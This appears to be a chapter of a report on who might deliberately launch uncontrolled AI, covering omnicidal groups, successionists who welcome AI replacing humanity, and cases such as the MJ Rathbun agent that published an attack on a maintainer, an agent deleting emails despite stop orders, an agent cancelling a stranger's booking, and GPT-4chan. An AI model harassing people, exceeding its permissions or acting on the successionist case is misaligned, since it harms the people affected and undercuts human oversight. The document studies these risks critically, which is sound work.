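In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would act in ways that destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. He asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A single bomb destroys only one city, so it would take hundreds of attackers to devastate civilisation, and Bostrom thinks the world contains that many. Some would act out of hatred or revenge, others because of delusions or an extortion plot, and a few just to see what happened.

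Bostrom then varies how hard the weapon is to make and how much it destroys. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make a modest-sized nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. But if the same five people could make a pathogen that killed billions from a single release, one successful group would be enough, and he expects civilisation would probably end within a few years. An AI agent able to overpower humanity would resemble the pathogen, so the risk would depend on the chance that at least one capable person or group launches one.

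Bostrom assumes that any randomly chosen person has a small but appreciable chance of wanting to cause mass death. He calls this assumption plausible but doesn't count such people. His examples are Aum and al-Qaeda, which both sought nuclear and biological weapons and, he thinks, would probably have used them. These examples are good evidence that some groups would use a terrible weapon. They are weaker evidence that such groups would launch an AI agent nobody controls, since it would be no use to the extortionists Bostrom also has in mind.

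The astronomer Milan Ćirković replied to Bostrom by proposing to shrink the apocalyptic residual by deradicalising people. That would help a good deal if nuclear bombs were easy to make, because half as many attackers would mean roughly half as many ruined cities. It would do little more than Bengio's similar proposals against a weapon that needs only one user to cause a catastrophe.

### Torres on what attackers want

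Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies human extinction, has looked more closely at the people involved. *Who would destroy the world?* (2016), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, uses a thought experiment to show why the people matter and how counting weapons can mislead. In one world, almost everybody has access to weapons that could destroy it. In another, there is only one such weapon, and a quarter of the population has access to it. The first world is safer if everyone in it is peaceful and some people in the second are not.

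In *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, Torres sorts dangerous people by their aim: to kill a large part of the population, to destroy civilisation, to set off global violence or an apocalyptic war, or to cause human extinction. Earlier work sorted them by identity and motive, such as religious belief in the apocalypse or radical environmentalism. Sorting by aim can group people with very different motives together and separate people whose motives are similar.

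An uncontrolled agent suits some of these aims better than others. Someone who wants to kill most people usually wants to spare some, and someone who wants an apocalyptic war usually expects a particular side to win. Both need control over who is killed. For someone who hates industrial civilisation, the problem is that an AI needs electricity and chips, so it might keep power stations and factories running. An uncontrolled agent best suits someone who wants human extinction, because they don't need it to spare anyone. Aum mostly wanted an apocalyptic war. Bartkus may have sympathised with the aim of extinction, although a bomb at one clinic could not bring it about.

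The typology helps to show who might choose such an agent but not how many such people there are, and the historical record doesn't show this directly either. Bleek knew of only two private attempts to make biological weapons and spread them through the air, one by Aum and one by whoever posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists in 2001. There may be so few because hardly anyone wants to kill on this scale, or because people who want to can see that they have no way of doing it and so never try. Both explanations are probably true to some extent, and a cheap and capable agent would affect only the people who want to kill on this scale but lack the means.

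### What an agent would change

Aum's failures are reassuring only if future attackers would face the same obstacles. A capable AI could supply much of the scientific knowledge and tell a leader that a plan made no sense when his followers wouldn't. It could not do the laboratory work itself. An agent with money might hire people to do it, but they could make the same mistakes as Endo, or become suspicious and call the police. An agent that did its damage through software would avoid this problem.

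The larger change might be how long people have to stay committed. Aum's programme needed dozens of people to keep working for years, and they often lost their nerve. When police arrested three leaders over a land purchase in 1990, the group expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities. Shortly before the sarin attack in 1995, a member assigned to prepare botulinum toxin for release at a subway station decided not to load the sprayers. One person could deliberately launch an autonomous AI in an evening. That person might then have second thoughts too late, as Robert Morris did when he tried to stop his worm.

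For now, such a plan would most likely fail at building the agent, since even one that only spreads takes a skilled team to build. A group as credulous as Aum might well have spent a fortune on an agent that did nothing useful. Most others who want mass death would probably also fail to build a useful agent for at least some years.

Aum did not give up when its weapons failed. The liquid it sprayed from trucks in 1990 was harmless, and in 1995 it was still looking for a weapon that worked. Danzig found it striking that the group "kept coming back to this", and compared the danger from cults to Russian roulette, in which most chambers are empty. A group like that would probably try again each time somebody released a better open-weight model.

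## People who want AI to replace humanity

Successionists are people who would accept or welcome AI replacing humanity. They include scientists whose work made modern AI possible, so some of them could build an advanced AI, which few people who want mass death could do. Most successionists show no wish to hurt anyone, and they tend to describe AI as humanity's descendant.

A person can predict that AI will replace humanity, accept the prospect, work towards it openly, or release an uncontrolled agent to bring it about. Only the last is a deliberate launch. Prediction alone doesn't make someone a successionist, since many people who expect AI to take over are horrified by the idea.

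Sigal Samuel's 2026 Vox article, *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, defines successionists more narrowly, as people who think it is wrong to hold AIs down or even to align them with human values. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the label draws attention away from people who want humans to turn themselves into digital beings. That objection is fair for the wider debate, but people who hope to merge with an AI need it to cooperate with them, so they have little reason to release one that nobody controls.

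### Expecting succession and accepting it

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, received the Turing Award in 2025 for his work on reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and error. In an interview that year with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, he argued in four steps that succession is inevitable. He said that no government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, so nobody can impose a single plan; that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works; that they won't stop at the human level; and that over time the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

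The last step seems the weakest. Among people, power doesn't follow intelligence very closely, although the gap between people and a superhuman AI could be much larger than the gap between any two people. The first step could also fail if the main powers agreed on limits. Even if all four steps are right, it follows only that power will move to AI "or to AI-enabled, augmented humans", not that everyone else will die.

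Sutton both predicts that AI will succeed humanity and argues that people should accept it. He told Patel that the present state of the world is "pretty bad", that people can choose to see AIs as their offspring, and that humans should not feel entitled to run things because they were here first. Torres's Truthdig article *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes him as saying that AIs may "displace us from existence" and that people should not resist the succession. But he also told Patel that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people", a condition that a secret launch would break.

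Google co-founder Larry Page's reputation as a successionist rests mostly on the account of the physicist Max Tegmark, who reported in *Life 3.0* that Page had called digital life the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. A Wall Street Journal essay by David Price repeated the story, and Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes Price's summary that Page thought it would be wrong to restrain digital minds. If Tegmark's account is right, Page accepted succession, though he may have put it differently himself.

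It is less clear whether Elon Musk wants AI to replace humanity. In October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main software. Torres (2026) says in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took this to mean that AI should replace humans. He didn't quite say that, since someone could be proud of starting superintelligence and still hope to be around afterwards. Teslo (2026) notes in *Handing over humanity* that Musk first became interested in AI as a way to oppose Page's views. She gives a clearer example of someone who accepts replacement, the writer Ginevra Lily Davis, whose essay "The Silicon Man" proposes that creating our successors might fulfil humanity's purpose.

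### Working towards it openly

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist, helped to invent a type of neural network that Google later used for speech recognition on Android phones. In Deutsche Telekom's 2017 *Video-Interview with Prof. Jürgen Schmidhuber, often described as the father of AI*, he said he had been trying since the 1980s to build "something capable of replacing me". He called this the natural next step for mankind and said nobody had reason to worry. He expects AIs to spread through the galaxy because most resources lie outside the Earth's biosphere, which may be why he is not worried. However, an AI seeking resources would presumably start with the nearest ones, which are on Earth.

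Hugo de Garis, who led projects to build artificial brains in Belgium and China, used the word "artilects" for future machines trillions of times more capable than people. De Garis (2001) wrote in *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* that human extinction would be "less significant than not seeing the birth of the artilects". He admitted that this sounded monstrous. He also predicted that billions of people would die in a war between "Cosmists", who want to build artilects, and "Terrans", who would kill to prevent it. He continued his research but publicised the danger so that humanity could stop the work if it chose.

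*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, an early text of effective accelerationism (e/acc), bases the movement's case on physics. The movement's co-founder published it in 2022 under the name Beff Jezos. It argues that the universe favours matter that captures energy and turns it into entropy, and that intelligence helps matter do this. It says the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" and recommends working directly on technology that moves intelligence onto other materials. It also opposes central control, arguing that no authority understands a complex society well enough to steer it.

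Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, accepts humanity's replacement only by what he calls a "worthy successor". His podcast, The Trajectory, has a series on posthuman intelligences that, in his words, "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". At an invitation-only symposium he organised at the New York Academy of Sciences, Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing. Faggella told him he was in "probably the only room in the country" where most people disagreed. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites Faggella among successionists who explicitly oppose human torment and destruction.

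### The case for succession

The best argument for succession starts from the premise, which many of its opponents accept, that a mind's moral worth depends on what it can experience, understand and care about, whether it runs on cells or chips. If so, an AI with a rich enough inner life would matter as much as a person. It might also live better, without disease or ageing, and understand things that no human brain could. A future with many such minds could contain far more good than one limited to humans.

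Successionists object that permanent human control would subordinate minds at least as valuable as ours. Sutton has argued that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*. Permanent control may also be impossible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, has no sympathy for replacement but thinks that every plan to build superintelligence and keep humans in charge is unstable or has a worse flaw. Successionists conclude that people should let their successors take over and try to be glad about it.

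Even if these claims about the moral worth of AI are right, they show that people should treat such minds well, but not that people should leave the world to them, just as the parents of a brilliant child have no duty to disappear. To justify replacement, a successionist must also claim that humans and AIs can't share the future, or that only the total amount of good matters and AIs would use our resources better. Torres, who opposes successionism, doubts that sharing would last, because superior beings would have no reason to keep people who used up resources and contributed nothing. If so, that is also a reason not to build them. Mowshowitz draws a similar conclusion about superintelligence.

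### Replies to the case

Nobody knows whether an AI successor would experience anything. If it didn't, humanity would have left the universe to machines that feel nothing, and nothing that happened there would be good or bad for anyone. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* answers this worry by predicting that conscious intelligences would outcompete unconscious "zombie" ones. That is a lot to assume, since viruses compete very successfully and, as far as anyone can tell, feel nothing.

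A conscious successor might still have terrible values. When Sutton suggested feeling kinship with future minds, Patel replied that the Nazis were human too, and that most people would object to handing power to a generation of Nazis. Sutton asked whether there are any universal values to teach. Patel didn't think so, but said parents still raise their children to be honest. Anyone who thinks aligning AI is wrong gives up this chance to influence the successors. Faggella's insistence on a worthy successor is more defensible, though somebody has to decide what counts as worthy.

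Another problem with the argument from physics is that even if the universe does tend towards something, people can reasonably prefer something else. A reader of the e/acc notes imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a patient's cancer because the "will of the universe" is for her body to feed other living things.

Replacing humanity also raises the problem of consent. In *The Artilect War*, de Garis has the Terrans accuse the Cosmists of supreme selfishness for risking everyone's lives and not just their own. Sutton's condition that change be voluntary would meet this objection if anyone could satisfy it. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Alignment and succession* imagines one way to do so, in which people come to admire their own AI so much that they let it continue as their descendant instead of having children. That would respect those people's choices, but if AIs ended up with most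 of the power, people who chose differently would also have to live with the result.

The objection that should trouble successionists most may be that humans can't take back control once they have lost it or died, though they could still hand it over later if they waited. This objection doesn't require successionists to value humans above AIs. Suppose a civilisation of AIs would last a billion years. Waiting a century would use up one ten-millionth of that time. If the wait improved the chance of getting a good successor by even one in a million, the expected gain would be about ten times the loss. A successionist who believes in an enormous future should therefore be in no hurry, unless they expect the wait to become a permanent ban or another group to release something worse first.

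### Has anyone called for an uncontrolled release?

None of the people named here has publicly advocated releasing an uncontrolled agent to replace humanity. The closest phrase, that digital minds should be left "off the leash", comes from Price's description of Page's view. Price also describes an outlook that Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* sums up as the belief that advanced artificial life forms should be "let loose". In context, both phrases seem to be about leaving AI in general unrestrained, and neither describes a plan for a particular agent.

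The e/acc notes come fairly close in principle to endorsing the deliberate launch of autonomous AI, because they recommend trusting a competitive process over any authority. Someone could take that as permission to release many agents and let the fittest survive. But the process the notes describe is mainly a free market, where companies own what they build.

Supporters of "handover" want humanity to survive but want a benevolent AI to control humanity's future. Teslo reads the blogger Scott Alexander as favouring a version in which people build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that it is fully aligned, and then ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Although this proposal aims to help people, it fits the definition of a deliberate launch well, because whoever gave that instruction would knowingly give up control of an agent with a very open-ended goal. The plan's safety depends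 on the check beforehand and on who decides that the AI has passed.

A lack of public advocates is only modest evidence that nobody holds the more extreme view, because anyone planning a release would have good reason to hide it. De Garis made this point about himself in 2001, writing that a true Cosmist would "keep quiet" and get on with the work.

### How common these views are

No survey seems to have asked AI researchers or the public directly whether AI should replace humanity. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) surveyed more than 500 AI researchers about whether AI could have experiences and whether developers should build such systems. Many researchers could take the possibility of AI having experiences seriously without wanting AI to replace humanity.

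Polls about AI being in charge are more common. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports a Blue Rose Research poll that asked just over 2,000 American adults about futures that AI companies regard as successful. Of those polled, 59 percent rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI, 68 percent wanted humans to make all major decisions, and 72 percent opposed legal rights for AI.

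Younger people responded rather differently in a survey by the Haskins Emerging Issues Center, according to the religion website Beliefnet. Of 1,496 likely voters aged 18 to 39, 41 percent supported giving an advanced AI system authority over most public policy decisions, and 49 percent strongly opposed it. Thirty-five percent supported giving "an advanced AI system the authority to control all of the world's largest militaries", though the stated purpose of reducing deaths from war probably made the idea more attractive. Neither poll provides evidence that supporters of AI government would also accept human extinction.

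De Garis asked audiences at his talks to vote on whether to build artilects "despite the risk that they might decide" to wipe out humanity. The result was usually between 60 to 40 in favour and 60 to 40 against. People who go to a talk on godlike machines are hardly typical, and voting to run a risk is different from wanting the outcome. Still, the votes suggest that curiosity and awe can outweigh great danger, at least for people voting in a lecture hall.

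The best figures for people who work on AI are guesses. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) relays Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community supports handover. The estimate doesn't come from a survey, and it covers handover rather than successionism, which Teslo thinks is uncommon. But she reports overhearing people in San Francisco say it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better replaced them.

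The number of people who want AI to replace humanity may grow. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, a forum post from October 2025, argues that because the dangers of AI are painful to think about, people will be drawn to ideas that make replacement seem heroic or inevitable. That is plausible, though the same discomfort could just as easily lead people to deny that AI will ever be powerful. The argument also has no bearing on whether the successionists are right.

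### Freeing AI for its own sake

Someone who doesn't want AI to replace humanity could still release one because they think it is suffering or imprisoned. The best-known person to have had such concerns is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient. He appealed to the public by publishing conversations with it, and Google fired him. He didn't release the model, but his case showed that an employee of a leading AI company could sincerely believe that its product was a person.

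Many people would share the concern if they thought AI could suffer. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of Americans on what humanity should do "if a large language model develops the capacity to suffer". About 68 percent agreed that people must avoid causing it unnecessary suffering, and 50 percent that people must respect its personhood. These answers are compatible with the 72 percent who opposed legal rights for AI in the Blue Rose poll, since most people presumably don't think today's models suffer. If many of them changed their minds, sympathy for AI could become an ordinary political cause, and nearly all of its supporters would campaign for laws. A few might act directly, as some animal rights activists have by releasing mink from fur farms.

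A person trying to free an AI would probably be less selective than a successionist, and would release the system they were attached to even if it was not very capable. Robert Morris tried to stop his worm within hours, but someone who sees shutting down an AI as killing it would more likely pay for new servers and hide copies from the authorities. This help could keep a weak agent running for a long time, though it would also give investigators a person to look for.

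### How much the motive matters

The weakest part of Bengio's argument that one person is enough is whether anyone has both the skill and the will to launch a dangerous AI. Successionism makes such a person easier to imagine. Successionists may run laboratories or have access to a company's best models, and they can raise money openly because most of their work looks like ordinary AI research. Someone convinced that a future of AIs would be vastly better could also see a launch as a sacrifice for the greater good rather than an attack, and the threat of prison or their own death might not deter them.

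On the other hand, successionists have high standards for a successor, so most would presumably wait for a model far more capable than a small open-weight one that can barely install itself on a television box. This reduces the danger in the near term, but an eventual launch could involve one of the strongest systems in existence. An employee who leaked such a system would be much more dangerous than an outsider who downloaded an old model.

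People who want AI to replace humanity can currently work towards that legally and with funding from investors, so they would gain little from launching an autonomous AI in secret. That could change if governments imposed strict and lasting limits on AI, because a few of them might conclude that acting alone was their last chance. This risk hardly counts against having such limits, but it is a reason to guard the most capable models closely while the limits are in force.

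The more immediate risk is probably carelessness. A developer who thinks losing control to AI would be fine, or even admirable, has less reason to spend time and money preventing it. Such a developer may never decide to launch a rogue AI, but may not try hard to avoid building one.

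## The coding agent left running without supervision

A person can be careless with an AI agent without having any opinion about the future of humanity. In February 2026 an anonymous person left a coding agent running on the internet, apparently to see whether it could help with scientific software. After a volunteer rejected some of its code, the agent published an article attacking him.

The volunteer, Scott Shambaugh, helps maintain matplotlib, a free charting library that programmers download about 130 million times a month. He told the story that month in four blog posts, all titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

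### The rejected code

The agent went by the name MJ Rathbun. It had its own blog and its own account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. (A reader of Shambaugh's blog traced the name to Mary Jane Rathbun, a zoologist who specialised in crustaceans. The agent ran on OpenClaw, which has a lobster theme.)

On the evening of Tuesday 10 February, the agent began a long stretch of activity, during which it submitted a small change meant to make matplotlib faster. Matplotlib requires a human who understands the change to vouch for any new code, because low-quality AI contributions had been taking up the volunteers' time. Shambaugh had also set this task aside for beginners, and had spent longer writing it up than doing it himself would have taken. He closed the request. The maintainers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile to be worthwhile, so they would have rejected the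 code whoever wrote it.

Eight hours into its run, the agent published an article of about 1,100 words in which it accused Shambaugh of prejudice and of guarding his territory out of insecurity. According to Shambaugh's first post, the agent had gone through his past contributions, searched the internet for personal information, and presented invented details as fact. The agent then posted a link under the rejected code with the comment "Judge the code, not the coder", which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted on his blog. Later in the same run it published an apology but left the article up.

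The article persuaded some people. About a quarter of the comments that Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, mostly where someone had linked to the agent's blog rather than his. He didn't expect lasting damage, but he was unusually well prepared. He already knew how such agents worked, had removed his personal details from data brokers' sites, and had time to draft a reply the same day.

### What the operator says

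The operator came forward anonymously about six days after the article appeared and said they had set up the agent as a social experiment. The agent had standing instructions to find bugs in science-related projects, fix them and submit the fixes. It was also told to blog about its work, so that the operator could read the blog instead of dealing with messages.

The operator said the agent ran on a virtual machine that kept it away from their personal data. They switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. The operator doesn't seem to have named the models, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* lists the model as unknown.

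The operator described their supervision as "five to ten word replies". They would ask what code the agent had fixed, and when it reported that somebody had commented on its work, they usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". They denied ordering the article or reading it before it went up. The post also contains the words "I did tell it what to say", but the context suggests a missing "not". When the agent reported the complaints, the operator told it "you should act more professional" and did nothing else.

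The agent kept running for six days after it published the article, and the operator has not explained why. During that time it submitted code to other projects and wrote on its blog. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down, and the GitHub account was inactive by the time of his last post. Nobody but the operator can check whether they switched the agent off for good or gave it a new name.

### How far to believe the operator

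GitHub's records support part of this story. They show activity at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, which Shambaugh considers good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. The long posts also appeared faster than a person could have researched and written them.

But the public records don't include the messages between the operator and the agent. If the operator had typed one instruction to hit back at Shambaugh, the records would look much the same. A reader named Daniel Feenberg wrote in a comment on Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026), a blog post about the case, that nobody can know the agent was autonomous without seeing the prompt.

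Shambaugh estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent wrote the article without direction, a 20 percent chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5 percent chance that a person was pretending to be an AI. The agent attacked nobody else and then apologised, which would be odd for a troll. But the operator could have made up the whole account. Somebody also created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within two hours of the story going viral, although Shambaugh thinks it was more likely an opportunist. His estimates are one person's judgement, but they seem reasonable.

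He also thinks it matters less than people suppose whether the operator ordered the article, because personalised harassment has become easy either way. That is true for future victims, but the answer matters a good deal for understanding people who deliberately launch autonomous AI, since an operator who ordered the article was simply using an AI to harass someone.

### How one person can start an agent and walk away

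According to *Agents Unleashed*, software developer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw in November 2025 as a personal assistant for tasks such as managing calendars and summarising emails. It runs on the user's own computer and connects a language model to email, messaging apps and other services. Four features of the usual set-up make it easy to leave such an agent running unsupervised.

The first is a written persona. OpenClaw keeps it in a text file called SOUL.md, which the agent reads at the start of each session and may edit. MJ Rathbun's file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". Its "only real rule" was not to be an asshole or leak private information, and everything else was "fair game". A person probably wrote the free speech line, because it misspells "amendment", a mistake that language models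 rarely make. The agent may have added the line about standing down, since the operator said they didn't know when either line had gone in.

The file contains no instructions to be cruel. Shambaugh also found no sign of jailbreaking, the use of elaborate prompts to get around a model's safety training. He thinks the agent may have treated his refusal as an obstacle and tried to pressure him into accepting the code. One of his readers suggested that it simply responded the way people on the internet do. The second explanation fits the rest of its behaviour better, since an agent with a plan to get its code accepted is unlikely to have apologised and moved on to other projects.

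OpenClaw also runs the agent on a schedule, with a "heartbeat" that wakes it at intervals and jobs that start at set times. The *OpenClaw Setup Guide*, written by a user, suggests a heartbeat every 30 minutes during waking hours and telling the agent to stay quiet if it has nothing to report. MJ Rathbun's operator went further and told the agent to create and manage its own reminders for almost everything, including finding new projects and answering comments.

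Stored memory lets an agent continue its work from one session to the next. In Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson*, a user describes telling an agent that it was going round in circles. The agent then wrote itself a note to be more structured, and mostly followed it. Such notes are useful, but an agent left alone for two weeks may be following instructions its operator has never read.

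Finally, the agent can have its own accounts. MJ Rathbun could publish without using anyone else's identity, which protected its operator but left its target, Shambaugh, with nobody to complain to. He had to ask everyone who ran an OpenClaw agent to check whether this one was theirs.

The operator could have stopped the agent at any time by shutting down the virtual machine. GitHub could have suspended the agent's account, but the agent would still have had a computer and a model. The companies supplying the models could also have cut it off, but each saw only some of the requests, and a request for help with an angry blog post might not have looked alarming. The operator described using these outside providers, which doesn't fit the claim by Theahura, the blogger behind 12 Grams of Carbon's *Tech Things*, that there are no obvious points of leverage because everything runs on local hardware.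 That claim would be true of an agent using an open-weight model on its owner's machine.

### The argument over the word "rogue"

David Krueger, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal who trained under Bengio, used the case to open an opinion piece in Fortune, *Rogue AI is already here* (2026). His second example is Summer Yue, whose job at Meta is to make sure agents behave. She had told her own agent not to act without her approval, but it began deleting her emails in bulk and kept going when she told it to stop. In the third, an agent in China diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Krueger called three cases in three weeks a pattern, although the article about Shambaugh had appeared more than six weeks before his piece.

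His point about what agents can now do is stronger. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot produced threats to blackmail and expose a professor, and few people worried because it had no way to carry them out. An agent with a search engine and a blog could carry out such threats.

Other writers think the word "rogue" is harmful. The journalist Eoin Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, argues that it implies the agent independently decided to do something prohibited, and that it excuses the companies responsible. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls the word an unhelpful anthropomorphism. Both articles are about agents that escaped company tests, but the objection applies at least as well to an agent with an anonymous owner. Feenberg applied it to this case, writing that an AI can no more take responsibility than a typewriter can, and that any blame belongs to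 the human.

The critics are right to blame the operator, who could switch the agent off more easily than a boss can dismiss an employee. A comment posted from MJ Rathbun's account used autonomy as an excuse, arguing that a boss can dismiss a misbehaving employee while an operator can do little to an agent beyond adding a note to its prompt. But the typewriter is a poor comparison, because a typewriter can't write and publish 1,100 words about a stranger while its owner sleeps. One of Shambaugh's readers came closer by comparing the operator to someone who leaves a gun where a monkey can find it.

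If a rogue AI is one that nobody can reliably direct or stop, MJ Rathbun wasn't one, because its operator could have stopped it at any time. Yue also managed to stop her agent, though only by shutting it down. Krueger's headline is therefore premature for at least two of his three cases. Higgins's definition gives a less clear answer. The article arguably broke the one real rule in the persona file, but the same file also contained instructions to call things out and not to let humans intimidate it, and an agent can't follow all of its instructions when they contradict each other.

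### Was it a deliberate launch?

The operator's account clearly fits most of the definition. They knew the agent would act without asking, and they wanted it to. The agent's goal was also open-ended, because there is always another bug to fix.

Effective control is harder to judge. The operator could switch the agent off, but the agent published its article within hours of starting its run, and the operator says they heard about it afterwards. They had no effective control over harms that quick, but they did over anything that took weeks, such as a long campaign against Shambaugh. The case is therefore a deliberate launch in a weak sense, and it fits that description better than ChaosGPT, whose user approved of the agent's goals and could watch each step on screen.

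If the operator ordered the article, the case would resemble that of the hacker who used Anthropic's coding agent for extortion, and it wouldn't be a deliberate launch of autonomous AI.

### Recklessness needs no ideology

A person can launch an agent recklessly for much more ordinary reasons than wanting mass death or the end of human control. The operator seems to have been curious and to have hoped to improve scientific software, and a great many people want an agent to fix their code or sort their email.

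Users also have a reason to leave the agent unsupervised, since an assistant that asks permission at every step saves little time. Krebs on Security (2026) quotes the security firm Snyk on engineers whose agents fix tests and submit code while the engineers are away from their desks. Dania Durnas, a security writer whom Shambaugh quotes, says of OpenClaw that "It's only useful when it's dangerous." In *Revenge of the Angry Bot*, Elizabeth Spiers connects the case to what the sociologist Diane Vaughan calls the normalization of deviance, in which people come to accept a bad practice because nothing has gone wrong yet. Each week without an incident makes it seem more reasonable to leave an agent unsupervised for another.

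Far more people therefore launch agents recklessly than maliciously, but the reckless ones usually give their agents mild goals. In August 2026, Willison recorded another example, in which an OpenClaw agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.6 discovered that an Australian gym's booking system let anyone cancel other people's reservations. The agent tried this on the person at the top of a waiting list, then reported that its user had moved from fourth place to third. That was unfair to a stranger, as the article was to Shambaugh, but neither agent had much reason to copy itself across the internet or hurt large numbers of people.

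A thousand launches like these would probably cause a lot of unpleasantness but no catastrophe. The danger is that people will keep these habits as agents improve. Someone who has left a weak agent alone for months without trouble may well do the same with its more capable replacement, which could do much more damage before anyone checked on it.

The six days after the article are perhaps the most worrying part of the case. The operator knew the agent had harmed someone and, unlike Robert Morris with his worm, could have stopped it at once, but left it running. Shambaugh guesses that the operator was too interested in how the experiment would turn out. They might have acted faster if the agent had been attacking a hospital, but being able to stop an agent does little good if the operator would rather let it run.

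## GPT-4chan and the arithmetic of many possible launchers

Like MJ Rathbun's operator, the AI researcher and YouTuber Yannic Kilcher acted without asking anyone's permission. In 2022 he trained a language model on posts from one of the internet's most hateful message boards, used it to run bots that posted there, and published the weights. Many other researchers were appalled but had no say in the decision.

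### A prank with downloadable weights

Kilcher made GPT-4chan by training GPT-J, an open-weight model, further on 3.3 million threads from /pol/, the "Politically Incorrect" board of the anonymous forum 4chan. According to Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022), he ran nine bots for 24 hours, and they wrote about 15,000 posts, more than a tenth of everything on the board that day. Many users took roughly two days to notice, as Engadget's *AI trained on 4chan's most hateful board is just as toxic* reports, and they were still accusing each other of being bots days after he had switched his off. *Automated Trolling*, an academic account of the case, adds that after users noticed the bots, Kilcher adjusted them and ran them again. They wrote about 30,000 posts in all.

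On 3 June he released a video about the project and put the model on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. The argument began on the model's page, where KCramer, in *Decision to Post*, asked why letting it write 30,000 unfiltered posts had seemed a good idea. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate", but he had kept the model up because it came with clear warnings and might help people study such systems. The company then rushed out a feature that made users request access, and soon afterwards blocked downloads altogether. By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, according to The Gradient (2022), an online magazine about AI, and one user had put a copy on the Internet Archive.

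The safety researcher Lauren Oakden-Rayner wrote that the experiment "would never pass a human research #ethics board", as Fortune (2022) reported. Later in June, Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford circulated a statement condemning the deployment. They accepted that there could be good reasons to train a model on toxic speech, such as detecting it, but saw none for deploying the bots. By early July, 360 people had signed, including Bengio.

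Kilcher told Vice that he was a YouTuber, not an academic, and that the project was "a prank and light-hearted trolling". He had limited the number of posts and kept the bots' code to himself. He also asked his critics for one instance of harm, or for anything harmful that GPT-4chan could do and GPT-J could not. Os Keyes, a doctoral researcher, replied that nobody has to wait for a fire before criticising a person who throws petrol-station gift cards over a prison wall. Keyes seems right. If the release did little damage, that was partly luck, because Kilcher couldn't control what more than a thousand strangers did with the model. He did say in The Verge's *YouTuber trains AI bot on 4chan’s pile o’ bile* (2022) that, if he had to criticise himself, he would mostly criticise the decision to start the project at all.

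The bots were hardly agents, and Kilcher could turn them off, so this was at most a very mild deliberate launch. It is more useful as an example of how such decisions get made. GPT-J and the collection of 4chan posts were both public, so many people could have built the same thing, but few seem to have wanted to. *GPT4chan Series Release*, which presents similar models trained later on newer open weights, complains that for a long time nobody else had made a serious attempt. Still, one person was enough for the model to exist and for copies of it to spread.

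### The most optimistic person decides

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain why this keeps happening even among people who mean well. Suppose several people can each take some action alone, and each wants to take it only if it would do more good than harm. Nobody knows its true value, so each person makes an estimate, and some estimates are too high. If the action is harmful, the people who see this hold back, but it still happens if even one person wrongly judges it beneficial. Such actions therefore happen too often, and this problem, called the unilateralist's curse, gets worse as the number of people who could act grows.

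One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so earlier and hadn't. Austin reportedly thought a few rabbits "could do little harm", and they went on to destroy large areas of farmland. (They were also self-replicating, and nobody has managed to recall them.)

The mathematics is short. Let V be the action's true value, and let each person's estimate be V plus a random error. F is the cumulative distribution of the error, so F(x) is the chance that the error is below x. A person acts if their estimate is above zero, which happens with probability

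p = 1 − F(−V)

If N people make independent estimates, all of them hold back with probability F(−V)^N, so the chance that at least one acts is

1 − F(−V)^N

If an action has a true value of −1, and people's errors in estimating that value follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, each person acts only if their error is greater than 1. The probability of that is 16 percent. In a group of five, the chance that nobody acts is 0.84 to the fifth power, or 42 percent, so the chance that somebody acts is 58 percent. In a group of twenty, it is 97 percent.

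| True value | 1 person | 5 people | 20 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16% | 58% | 97% | almost 100% |
| −2 | 2% | 11% | 37% | almost 100% |
| −3 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 3% | 74% |

The bottom row is the most relevant to AI, because open-weight models can easily put a decision in the hands of a thousand people. An action whose harm is three times the size of a typical error is obviously bad to nearly everyone who considers it. A group of twenty will almost always leave it alone, but in a group of a thousand, someone will probably take it.

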